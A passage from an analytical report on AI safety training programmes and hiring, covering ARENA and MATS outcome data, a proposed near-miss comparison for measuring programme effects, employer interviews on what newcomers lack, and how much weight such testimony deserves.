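| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
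| Evaluations | 4.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Building an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method | 5.5 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 |

The gains are large and similar in both cohorts, although the second started lower in most subjects. But these are ratings of confidence, and ARENA did not test anyone's skill at the end. A 4 in January and a 7 in February may also not be on the same scale, because someone who has never trained an agent doesn't know how much there is to learn.

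ARENA tried to allow for this by asking people on the last day how accurate their first ratings had been. In ARENA 7.0, about as many people thought they had rated themselves too high as too low or about right. In ARENA 8.0, most thought their first ratings were about right, but a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low and only two thought too high, so the reported gains for ARENA 8.0 are, if anything, slightly too large.

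Participants' confidence rose most on tasks they had just practised. In ARENA 8.0, it rose by 4.7 points for building a PPO agent and by 3 points for reinforcement learning in general. ARENA's exercises have known answers, so finishing one is weak evidence that someone could debug an experiment nobody has run before.

The evaluations week of ARENA 8.0 was probably closer to real research, and only one of the 26 participants chose it as their favourite. Participants complained that the exercises were less polished than those in earlier weeks and that it was harder to tell whether they were on the right track. Some wanted to know what distinguishes a strong evaluation from a weak one. Researchers have to make that judgement for every new evaluation, and it depends more on taste than on engineering.

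Participants also estimated how long it would have taken them to learn the same material alone, averaging 9.4 weeks in ARENA 7.0 and 9.6 weeks in ARENA 8.0, compared with four weeks of teaching. One participant said that the speed mattered less than the structure and motivation to do the work at all. TARA's participants gave themselves, on average, a 42% chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone, and nine of the 19 put it at 30% or lower. People are bad at guessing what they would otherwise have done, but these answers suggest that a bootcamp helps partly by getting people to finish the exercises.

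ARENA has little to report on jobs so far. It listed no confirmed full-time jobs among ARENA 7.0 participants. Four were being considered for jobs, and one credited the course. Six people in ARENA 8.0 had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them as a direct result of the course. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither had been hired. But few people finish a job search by the last day of a course, and ARENA expected to learn more over the following months.

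### Which gap is cheaper to close

BlueDot's introductory course takes about 30 hours, or seven or eight weeks at the 2022 reading groups' pace of four hours a week. By the end, a participant should be able to explain the main arguments about AI risk and name the main areas of research.

Engineering takes longer, even for people who can already program. TARA's participants spent about 140 hours on the course, attending on 14 Saturdays and studying for almost three and a half more hours in most weeks. The organisers still had to leave out reinforcement learning, and estimated that covering all of ARENA's material would have taken 25 Saturdays. ARENA itself takes about 200 hours over five weeks.

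Costs per person vary even more than hours. TARA cost 899 Australian dollars (roughly 600 US dollars) per participant, with free rooms and volunteer organisers. Adding another student would have cost about 380 Australian dollars. An ML4Good bootcamp costs about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 for each of its 20 participants. Under MATS's terms for autumn 2026, a fellow could receive about $30,000 for living costs and computing over ten weeks, and MATS also pays for housing and staff.

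So basic context seems to take about a seventh as many hours to learn as basic engineering. But yams and colleagues estimate that a capable outside researcher could still need six months or more of training, or roughly 1,000 hours. Such a person can already run experiments, so engineering is unlikely to be most of what they lack. If yams and colleagues are also right that good judgement about AI risk comes only from long practice, 30 hours of reading teaches someone the arguments but not how to use them to choose an experiment.

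This estimate came from interviews, and nobody has measured how long the training takes. MATS also provides the mentoring that the estimate recommends, and its case to funders depends on newcomers needing months of it. Still, the general point is plausible for both gaps. An engineer who finishes ARENA's exercises is far from being able to work in the codebase of a large AI company, and someone who finishes a reading course is far from knowing which research matters. In both cases, what remains is harder to learn than what the course covered.

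Time is not the main obstacle for many people who come through outreach. The academics Hobbhahn talked to in 2022 could have found 30 hours, but few changed their research even when they agreed with him. A course can teach the arguments to people who turn up, but most of the effort goes into getting them to turn up and giving them a reason to act on what they learn.

Some people also learn about the field informally. ARENA shares a London office with other AI safety programmes and organisations, and participants in ARENA 8.0 repeatedly said they learnt most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. One said that they had learnt what people there considered important, which would help them to keep learning on their own. TARA's students had less of this, and its organisers listed too little contact with researchers and organisations among the course's weaknesses, along with too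 little support afterwards. They believe that the part-time format keeps at least 70% of the quality of a residential course, but they did not measure this. In the early results they report, 19 of the 21 people who started the course finished it. One of the 19 accepted a place on a research programme, and three people found part-time AI safety jobs because of their projects.

The material may also need to change as AI coding tools take over more of the programming. When ARENA asked participants in its 8.0 programme what else they wanted to learn, working with AI coding agents was one of the most frequent answers. Building a language model from scratch still teaches people what a correct one looks like, which should help them check an agent's code. But checking someone else's code is a separate skill, and a course that ends every exercise with a working program gives little practice in finding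 bugs.

### The case that programmes serve too many researchers

Chris Clay, who compiled the data on alumni of nine fellowships, thinks the programmes focus too much on training researchers when the field has a greater shortage of people for other roles. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who did not want to do research. None of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. As evidence of what the field needs, he cited a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism named leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit.

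In Clay's view, this imbalance does three kinds of harm. Research fellowships turn away people who would have been excellent at something else, such as an applicant who just misses a place but might be among the best 1% at government work. Newcomers also come to see research as the only way in, so thousands apply for fellowships and few write to organisations offering to do anything else. And when employers want evidence that a candidate cares about AI safety, a manager who has changed careers has nothing equivalent to a research fellowship to show them. Clay himself spent six months applying unsuccessfully for fellowships after a selective programme for school students.

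His case rests on about 30 hours of research and on conversations with people in the field, and he reports medium confidence in most of it. Kairos and Constellation later expected research fellowships to have about seven or eight times as many places in 2026 as fellowships for other staff, which supports his count. ML4Good has acted on a similar view by adding a governance track for people who don't plan to do research.

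Some of the people who replied to Clay disagreed with him about what the imbalance means. One, who had hired many people in the field, objected that Clay had wrongly grouped leadership and government expertise with management and communications, and that plenty of people were already working to train policy experts. This person had taught researchers to manage a team adequately, but could not give a manager without technical training enough understanding to set a research team's priorities. Clay replied that the comment had changed his mind. A mathematician who had worked in government agreed with the commenter, having once taught maths to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out of the lessons.

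Others said such programmes are scarce partly because organisations hesitate to host beginners. Bad operations work can damage the host organisation, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

These replies weaken the case for training more managers from outside, but they don't affect Clay's count. If technical understanding is so hard to teach late that employers prefer to teach management to researchers, then it is probably easier to teach engineers about AI risk than to teach engineering to people who know about AI risk but have no technical background. Most people on the community route have some technical background, though, so the comparison applies to only a few of them.

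### What programmes have published about their effects

In 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited the published evidence of 17 training programmes, including ARENA, BlueDot, MATS, SPAR, ERA and Anthropic's fellowship. The auditor used AI to find the claims and checked each figure against the programme's own page.

| What the programme had published or done | Programmes (of 17) |
|---|---|
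| Compared participants with rejected applicants or any other group | 0 |
| Chosen its measures of success before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published the full cost per successful outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

Without a comparison group, a programme can report what its alumni did next but not how much of it they would have done anyway. BlueDot, for example, has said that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such roles or saying how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, which runs a research fellowship in London, reported only in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security.

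The auditor argued that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Programmes usually address the first condition by asking their alumni, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything about the second. Several programmes gave different figures in different places, so their claims are hard to compare even within one organisation.

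The audit covered only what programmes had made public. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, had investigated MATS's effects in detail several times without publishing the results. AI Safety Camp was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, and Kidd suggested it had done so because it was struggling to raise money. Applicants and other funders can't check an unpublished investigation, though he may well be right about AI Safety Camp's motive.

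In an earlier analysis, BlueDot traced the 342 people who took its 2022 course, using their applications, public profiles and a January 2024 survey. When they applied, 18 of them (5%) were working on AI safety. Two years later, about 123 (37%) were doing so more or less full-time.

Of those 105 people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner or do better. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not otherwise have entered the field. So the course may have brought in up to about 6% of its participants. That figure is somewhat uncertain, because ChatGPT appeared during those two years and drew many people to the subject who had never taken a course.

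Holton and Yagudin, in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, reached a similar figure for a different programme, in which participants work on research projects in teams. Surveys of the camp's alumni would probably overstate its effect, because people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to reply. Arb Research therefore also looked up the careers of 101 participants, found those who had become more involved in safety research after the camp, and judged whether they would have done so without it. It estimated with 70% confidence that a future camp would turn 5–10% of its participants into new safety researchers. If nobody who ignored the survey had entered the field because of the camp, the share was 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

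Holton and Yagudin disclosed that the camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and that Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, which makes it notable that they published such a low figure. Still, the figure depends on someone judging from a career history whether a person would have entered the field anyway, and two careful people could easily disagree about that.

In an earlier MATS survey of its alumni, to which 46% replied, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Because this figure combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many people chose "probably". In the same survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. About 30% would have taken part without a stipend, which the auditor took as a sign that many fellows were motivated enough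 to have entered the field anyway.

Alumni also reported some larger effects. MATS quotes a respondent who said Apollo Research, the organisation Hobbhahn founded, would not exist without the programme. Jesse Hoogland, co-founder of the research organisation Timaeus, thought its research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later.

A newer survey of MATS alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents from the first eight or so cohorts, with the largest numbers from the sixth, seventh and eighth. This was probably about a quarter of all alumni, since MATS had trained more than 450 people by then. MATS warns that the survey was voluntary, that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that answers about what MATS caused are only the respondents' opinions.

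The survey also asked how MATS had helped them. The commentary ranks connections above skills, but the table beneath it ranks skills first. The table is more likely to be right, as elsewhere in the analysis. ARENA's participants also put skills first. Asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, ARENA 8.0 participants mentioned 39 things, of which 18 were machine-learning skills and knowledge and 12 were personal connections. In ARENA 7.0, 14 of the 46 mentions were of skills and 12 were of connections.

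The order matters for the two-gap hypothesis because a fellowship that mainly introduces people to employers could place them in good jobs without closing either gap. Its alumni would have contacts at a laboratory, but they would be no better at engineering and know no more about AI risk than the people it rejected.

### How a near-miss comparison works

The auditor proposed a near-miss comparison to find out how much programmes change people. Sociologists and economists have used the method to study early-career research grants and start-up accelerators, which also choose a few people from many applicants by score. A programme could run one on a past cohort as follows:

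1. Choose the measure of success before looking at any results, and publish it. The auditor suggested whether someone is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure.

2. Find the people who were just above the line when the programme made its offers, and those just below it. For MATS's summer 2026 round, these could be the lowest-ranked people with offers and those on the waiting list.

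3. Check that the two groups were alike beforehand, for example in degrees, years of work experience and earlier publications.

4. Look up what everyone did next, from public profiles and conference proceedings. The person who does this should not know who got in, so that a doubtful case doesn't count as a success for one group and a failure for the other.

5. Compare the two groups. If 60% of the people just above the line and 40% of those just below it are working in AI safety, the programme probably raised the chance by about 20 percentage points for people near the line.

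The last step changes how to read the figure that programmes usually report. The fellowship in this example would normally report that 60% of its fellows entered the field, but two-thirds of those entrants would have done so without the fellowship.

A fuller version, called regression discontinuity, uses everyone's scores. It fits one line to the outcomes of applicants below the cut-off and another to the outcomes of those above it. The gap between the lines at the cut-off is the estimated effect. This accounts for higher-scoring applicants tending to do better anyway.

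The comparison depends on chance largely deciding who falls on each side of the line, as it probably does in AI safety. When a senior researcher went back over early impressions of 60 junior researchers, the average rating had hardly changed, but individual ratings had typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

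Many applicants who just miss a place at MATS will join another fellowship, so even a good comparison would show how much better MATS is than their next option, not how much better it is than no fellowship. It would also count a job won through a mentor's introduction the same as one won through better skills. To separate the two, researchers would have to test fellows and near-misses on engineering and their understanding of AI risk, which they can't do from public profiles. ARENA rates skill before and after its course but does not ask about understanding of AI risk. MATS already asks applicants to rank AI risks, and could ask both groups the same question a year later.

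Programmes would also need permission to use the scores in this new way, because applicants gave their scores to support an admission decision. The auditor recommended getting their consent or documenting a legal basis, and analysing the data without names. In future, a tick-box on the application form would be enough.

### Objections to the comparison and what programmes could do

The most serious practical problem is the small number of people. If a programme compared the 60 people just above the line with the 60 just below, the 95% confidence interval around the 20-point effect in the example above would run from about 2 to 38 points. The programme would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference were at least about 25 points. For ARENA, with about 30 people on each side, the difference would have to be at least about 36 points. Regression discontinuity needs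 still more people.

The auditor's solution was to pool several programmes, which meant not knowing which ones worked. MATS could also pool its own cohorts. With three cohorts a year and 60 people in each comparison group per cohort, it could detect a difference of about 15 percentage points after one year. As one commenter pointed out, a small study that finds no effect would not show that a programme fails. A programme that fears this misreading could publish the range of effects consistent with its data.

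Someone who had rated hundreds of ML4Good applicants raised a different objection. Citing experience they called only circumstantial, they said a bootcamp exists mainly for its best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 or so combined. A near-miss comparison would not measure the programme's effect on those three, since it compares the 15th person with the 16th. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may change people near the admission cutoff more.

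Both could be right, since they concern different things. A small change in the career of someone who goes on to found a research organisation could outweigh a large change in someone else's. Hobbhahn was already preparing for safety work when he joined MATS and would probably have done it anyway, but a respondent to the MATS survey thought Apollo would not have existed without the programme. As the auditor acknowledged, a near-miss comparison helps a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

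ARENA may have a way to study stronger applicants too. Nine of the people it selected for ARENA 7.0 and eight of those selected for 8.0 could not attend for personal reasons. They had met the same standard as the participants, and some were presumably among the best. Seventeen people are too few for firm conclusions, and some may have missed the programme because they had found a job, or may have joined a later cohort. But ARENA's six earlier cohorts could add to the sample, and other programmes must also have people who accepted a place and then had to give it up.

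Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose the fellows, that the best of them will work only with the strongest applicants, and that MATS can't make them take anyone else. He also thought that every cohort matters if advanced AI is only a few years away, and that a fellowship's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are good reasons against the randomised trial that one commenter had suggested, which would have assigned some places by lottery. They don't apply to a near-miss comparison of past cohorts, which wouldn't change who gets in.

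MATS has no single cut-off. Each mentor ranks applicants separately, so an applicant with a high central score can miss out because one mentor preferred someone else. A study of the programme's effects would therefore have to use the waiting list in place of a cut-off.

Kidd also said that MATS mainly aims to bring people into the field faster, whether or not they would have come anyway. The auditor replied that this would make the comparison easier, because the date someone starts their first AI safety job is usually public. MATS could compare how many months its fellows and its near-misses took to find one.

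Of the programmes, ML4Good, which the audit had not covered, responded most directly. It published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives the alumni survey's response rate and the full cost per outcome, and tries to estimate outcomes for alumni who did not reply. ML4Good chose its measures before it surveyed alumni, though not before the cohorts ran. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

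## What hiring managers and mentors say newcomers lack

Most programmes can't show what their alumni learnt, so people in the field rely mainly on employers and supervisors to say what newcomers lack. Employers and supervisors have answered that question in three sets of interviews.

### Who asked whom

Yams and colleagues conducted the first set of interviews for MATS in the winter and spring of 2024. The 31 interviews lasted 30 to 120 minutes, and the interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. All spoke anonymously, and MATS published what it took to be their shared view instead of individual answers. It left governance organisations out of its comparison of employers because it had too little data on them.

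In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research did the second set of interviews as an update, speaking with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at organisations ranging from AI companies to think tanks and government bodies. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions and gives almost no counts.

The third is BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, for which BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The post does not explain how BlueDot chose them or what it asked. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) dates the post to 2026.

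### Iterators wanted, Connectors to spare

In 2024, what employers wanted depended partly on their size. Yams and colleagues ranked the needs of four groups.

| Who was asked | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A backlog of experiments to run |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplied the ideas |
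| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Growing teams needed managers |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | They preferred work on a few established topics |

University researchers also mainly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than the companies did. They particularly wanted research that related today's language models to the older literature on AI.

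From these answers, yams and colleagues inferred that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors. Few organisations wanted to hire one, while many applicants to MATS and similar programmes apparently hoped to become one, though MATS did not say how many. A small organisation also usually forms around one Connector's idea, so it has little use for a second. One reader compared asking organisations about Connectors to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A co-author replied that MATS had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations. The inference is therefore reasonable for the jobs available in 2024, but it doesn't show that the field had enough people with new ideas.

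Another reader argued that each extra person on the same line of research adds less than the one before. The co-author answered that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The co-author thought each line could absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money. Anthropic's interpretability team commented that managers were its most important hire at the time. It had struggled to find people who had worked in research or engineering, liked managing, and were enthusiastic about the team's research.

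Interviewees complained about the quality of aspiring Connectors' ideas, although an aspiring Connector sounds like the community entrant of the two-gap hypothesis, who knows the arguments but builds poorly. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, they replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because many people had ideas that weren't. This is a lack of research taste, which a month of programming exercises would do little to fix. Several growing organisations also thought that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. Since their leaders already had vision, they looked for people who worked well with others and knew a little about AI safety.

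### Too few people to supervise

MATS started the 2024 interviews partly to test a common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders. It found the claim only partly true, and mostly for mid-sized organisations. By late 2025, Teichman was reporting that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations in general.

This shortage affects how employers see newcomers. Suppose an organisation has money for six researchers, but its senior staff have time to supervise only two who need regular help. It can hire those two, or look for six who need almost none. Teichman found that organisations in this position usually look for people who can set their own direction and contribute at once. They turn away promising graduates who might do excellent work after a year with a patient supervisor. So when an employer complains that newcomers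 lack independence, part of the problem is how little supervision the employer can offer. A few larger organisations had room for more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

Employers who can't risk a mistake also want strong evidence about each candidate. According to Teichman, they give the most weight to having worked with the person, or to a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know, and less to publications, qualifications or interviews.

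Teichman's interviewees named several skills that technical candidates lacked. Research taste was the hardest to teach. They also wanted more of the machine-learning training that bootcamps provide, better communication across teams, and the judgement to know when quick, disposable code will do and when code has to last. Large AI companies and some safety organisations wanted people who could navigate large codebases written by others. For governance jobs, the main gap was experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Teichman had fewer interviews on governance jobs than on technical ones.

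Teichman reports that people can study some of this work only inside large AI companies, and that it takes senior engineering skills that usually come from years in industry. For example, an engineer who adds a safety measure to a product has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Someone who has just finished a reading course or a bootcamp will lack those skills, but an engineer with ten years at a technology company may have most of them without ever having heard of alignment. Of all the employers' complaints, this one comes closest to the engineering half of the two-gap hypothesis. However, it depends on how long someone has worked in industry, and many people who come in through the community have worked there too.

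Hiring managers also told BlueDot Impact that they wanted people who can lead work without much supervision. An engineer, for example, should be able to turn vague requirements into a working system and help a junior colleague who is stuck on a bug. The managers did not expect years of experience in AI safety, but they wanted candidates who could explain in their own words why the work matters. BlueDot's explanation is that these organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they want people with some motivation other than pay.

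BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is missing context about AI risk, and recommends its own 30-hour course. But the hiring managers' main difficulty was finding people who can lead, and BlueDot's conclusion doesn't follow directly from that. The two are consistent only if BlueDot means people who already have a strong record elsewhere, for whom context about AI risk may well be most of what remains to learn.

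It is hard to say how much employers' needs changed between 2024 and 2026, because the interviewers and probably many of the interviewees were different, and MATS's mentors were already short of time in the winter of 2023–24. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that he had not formally assessed them, but his impression was that the three labels still worked and the emphasis was shifting. He thought large AI companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly ones with exceptional taste or some of a Connector's originality.

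### The forecast about coding agents

AI agents were one reason for the shift. Organisations told Teichman that within two to five years they expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work that others have planned. Some teams at large AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own.

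Teichman calls the result a paradox, because the agents could raise the standard newcomers must meet. The agents do more of the work that juniors used to do, but they also create more checking, which juniors do badly. When a junior engineer accepts an agent's badly designed code, someone else may have to rewrite it later. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, since agents would run more of the everyday experiments. That would largely reverse the preferences of 2024. That year, yams and colleagues found no agreement among their interviewees about future needs.

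Part of the forecast has since become easier to check. In June 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude writes over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The figure comes from the company that sells Claude and covers only one employer, but it suggests that agents already write most of the code at a leading AI company. It does not show that Anthropic needs fewer junior engineers, because a company that can produce more code may also start more projects. Nor does it show who decided what the code should do, or how long people spent correcting it.

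If employers do stop hiring juniors, they may worsen their shortage of senior people. People usually learn to recognise bad code by writing and fixing a lot of it, and yams and colleagues think that Iterators develop taste by running many experiments. An organisation that gives all of this work to agents will train fewer people to a senior level. One reader of Teichman's findings asked where juniors could now go to build up experience. More hopefully, a beginner with good agents could run in a week the experiments that once took a month, and so develop taste sooner. Which of these happens probably depends on whether anyone senior has time to discuss the results with the beginner.

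The forecast also matters for the two-gap hypothesis. If agents write most of the code, programming slowly is less of a disadvantage for a community entrant than it was. But that person still has to notice when an agent's experiment measures the wrong thing, which takes engineering skill as well as taste.

### Generalists and the question of vocabulary

Several surveys conclude that posts outside research are the hardest to fill. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, April 2026) announced a new programme by Kairos and Constellation. Its definition of generalists includes programme managers, chiefs of staff, founders and people who run organisations. Drawing on their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, Topaz, agucova and Bates report that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other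 posts may attract hundreds of applications, of which five or fewer meet the main requirements.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI for its *Survey results*. They had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Its *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on a conversation with Kidd, adds research managers to the list. People who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves, and few want to manage other people's. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that Amplifiers were the field's easiest missed opportunity and that relatively few MATS alumni had gone into such roles.

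Employers disagree about how much a candidate for these posts needs to know about the field. The forum post *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025) argues that skilled outsiders often fail early in the hiring process because they lack "context". One person who hires for an AI safety organisation replied that candidates should understand ideas such as extinction risk and very fast AI progress, but need not know the phrase "takeoff speed". They also thought AI safety groups had hired too much from their own circles. Other employers seem to test for more specific knowledge, judging by the screening questions about events and vocabulary in *New talent is coming to AI safety*.

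Employers also disagree about how long it takes to learn enough. Several leaders told 80,000 Hours that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for someone talented, or with one to three years of relevant experience, though not for technical research. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that some participants in an earlier round of interviews thought a senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks. A commenter who had run a small AI safety organisation doubted this, unless the person also got a lot of individual mentoring. The commenter had once reduced other people's views to a few bullet points and wrongly thought this was enough to understand them.

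The type of job explains some of the disagreement. Topaz and colleagues think that an accountant or lawyer can usually do without much knowledge of AI safety, whereas a programme manager needs enough to spot an opportunity that an outsider would miss. Similarly, the engineer with a good team lead needed more risk context once she began choosing her own experiments. The type of job explains less when two employers hiring for the same job disagree about whether knowing the vocabulary or understanding the ideas matters. An interviewer could find out which of these a candidate lacks by asking them to explain in plain language how a system trained on human approval might go wrong.

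### What employers would change

The people Teichman interviewed made six suggestions for programmes. Three would give employers better information about candidates:

- Watch candidates for longer. A three-month project often doesn't show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision.
- Run four-week work trials as well. An organisation could try out four or five times as many people, although they would produce less research.
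- Have mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Academic references are of little use, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

The other three would give newcomers something they lack:

- Let fellows work together on a large shared codebase, where they would have to understand existing code and submit changes to it.
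- Place people interested in governance in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, where they could learn how policy is made.
- Teach researchers more about the field as a whole, including forecasting, the economics of computing power, which threats are plausible and which research addresses them.

Half of the suggestions would therefore make good newcomers easier to find without making any of them more skilled. MATS also emphasizes selection over training. Yams and colleagues wrote that choosing applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch in ten weeks. Kidd told Haimes that MATS selects the people it can move fastest into leading research or building the field, rather than those it would change most. This may be the best use of scarce mentors, but someone else would have to do the teaching that the two-gap hypothesis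 calls for.

The standard evaluation may also be less informative than employers hope. The separate scores that MATS mentors already give mostly rise and fall together, so a longer form could record the same general impression more times.

The shared codebase more directly addresses what employers say is missing. It would help community entrants who have only written short programs of their own, and probably also academics whose research code nobody else had to use.

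The last suggestion is close to a description of risk context, which is surprising because MATS expects its applicants to know about AI risk before they arrive, and under the two-gap hypothesis the community route should supply many such people. Employers may want a much deeper understanding than a reading course gives, or fellows may know less than programmes assume. Teaching more risk context might also be difficult. According to yams and colleagues, MATS fellows who had to read the AGI Safety Fundamentals material and attend discussions valued this less than a later cohort valued a similar but optional reading list.

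### No study sorts newcomers by route

None of these interviews or surveys recorded how newcomers had entered the field. Yams and colleagues sort people by type of researcher and by employer, Teichman separates technical from governance work, and BlueDot Impact describes needs by job. *New talent is coming to AI safety* comes closest, because its candidates came from other fields, but it mostly concerns jobs outside research and has no comparison group from inside the community. A manager who says newcomers lack taste could mean a student from a university group or a physicist who changed fields.

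If the two-gap hypothesis were right, we might expect managers to describe two kinds of newcomer with opposite faults. The closest they come is the 2024 contrast between inexperienced Connectors and Iterators who had proved themselves in industry or academia. But yams and colleagues do not report that employers found Iterators ignorant of AI risk. They mention only that an Iterator may at first be content to work on something because others have called it useful, and that Iterators become more discerning with experience. Employers' most common complaints, about independence and taste, apply to newcomers in general.

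This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. MATS and BlueDot did not report asking about recruitment routes, and managers may not know how their staff first heard about AI safety. Managers also see only people who applied, and usually only those who passed several filters.

A future interviewer could ask each manager how the last five newcomers they supervised entered the field and what each needed most help with in the first few months. With as many interviews as Teichman held, that would give up to 115 cases to compare.

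## How much weight the testimony deserves

Managers and mentors know things about newcomers that nobody has measured, so their testimony deserves some weight even though no interviewer asked about routes into the field. But they see only some newcomers, judge them imperfectly, and speak through organisations that have their own interests.

### Whom interviewers ask

MATS's interviewees in 2024 included funders and heads of organisations, who mostly hear about newcomers' problems secondhand and rarely watch a junior researcher debug. Employers who hire easily also have little reason to spend an hour discussing hiring. BlueDot probably found its managers among people it already knew.

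The number of surveys can make the testimony look broader than it is. The surveys by MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, and Kairos and Constellation, and the one Clay cited, drew more than 150 responses in total. But most of the respondents were anonymous and the field has few organisations, so one director could have given three or four of those responses. Leaders also read each other's posts, and some may report a shortage because they have read about it.

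### What earlier filters do to complaints

Managers tend to complain about whatever the earlier filters did not test. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 20% can code well and 20% have good research taste, and the two skills are unrelated. A coding test passes 90% of the good coders and 10% of the others. The manager then meets 180 good coders and 80 weak ones, so about 69% can code well. Only 20% have good taste, because nobody tested for it. The manager will truthfully report that most candidates can code and few have taste, although the two skills were equally rare among the applicants.

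This may be part of why employers complain so much about taste and independence, which are hard to test early. It also means that if a fellowship adopted a good test of taste, employers might soon complain that its alumni lacked something else.

When a filter tests for the quality managers complain about, their complaint probably understates the problem among newcomers in general. If managers still find engineering weak among people who passed a coding test, the people who failed it are probably weaker.

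### Anonymous summaries and interested reporters

When an interviewer reports a shared view without counts, readers can't tell whether 20 of 23 people mentioned a lack of taste or only eight did. Even a count would leave a lot of doubt. If 12 of 23 randomly chosen managers had mentioned it, the true share among all managers could plausibly be from about a third to 70%, and these managers weren't a random sample.

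Anonymity also lets people speak more freely. An interviewer could keep that benefit and still publish counts, along with the main objections of people who disagreed.

Organisations that train people tend to report needs that their own courses meet. MATS found that newcomers need months of mentoring, BlueDot that they need context on risk, and Kairos and Constellation that the field needs the generalists their new programme would train. They may all be right, and they may have started these programmes because they had already noticed the need. Cappelli (2015) similarly observes in *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages, and Skill Mismatches* that employers' associations are among the main sources of complaints about American workers' skills, although independent and government bodies have made similar claims.

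A report from someone with a stake in the claim is still evidence, but it should usually change people's minds less. Suppose BlueDot would report that newcomers lack context 90% of the time if they did lack it, and 70% of the time if they didn't. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely should then raise that only to about 56%. BlueDot also reported that employers' main difficulty was finding people who can lead, which a 30-hour course can't teach. If it would report that 80% of the time when true and 20% of the time when false, the same person should go from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a report that goes against the reporter's interest deserves more weight.

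### How noisy one person's judgement is

Managers can also misjudge the people they do meet. The anonymous senior researcher who went back over early impressions of 60 juniors rated each on how promising they had seemed at a meeting before 2021 and how promising they seemed later. All 60 were already motivated by AI safety at the time of that meeting. On the ten-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

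The average shows no sign that the researcher had been too generous or too harsh overall. With 60 people, chance could easily have moved it by 0.3 either way. The standard deviation matters more, because if the changes followed a bell curve, about one rating in seven changed by more than two points. Most of the ratings were between 5 and 8, so two points could take someone from near the bottom of the group to near the top.

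A rough calculation gives the correlation between the two ratings. If both have the same standard deviation (SD), the variance of the change equals 2 × SD² × (1 − correlation). That variance is 1.37² = 1.88. The researcher did not give the SD, but about 1.2 would fit ratings that mostly lie between 5 and 8, and would make the correlation 1 − 1.88 / 2.88 = 0.35. An SD of 1.0 would make it 0.06, and 1.5 would make it 0.58. So the researcher's first impressions probably had some predictive value, but left most of the later differences between people unexplained.

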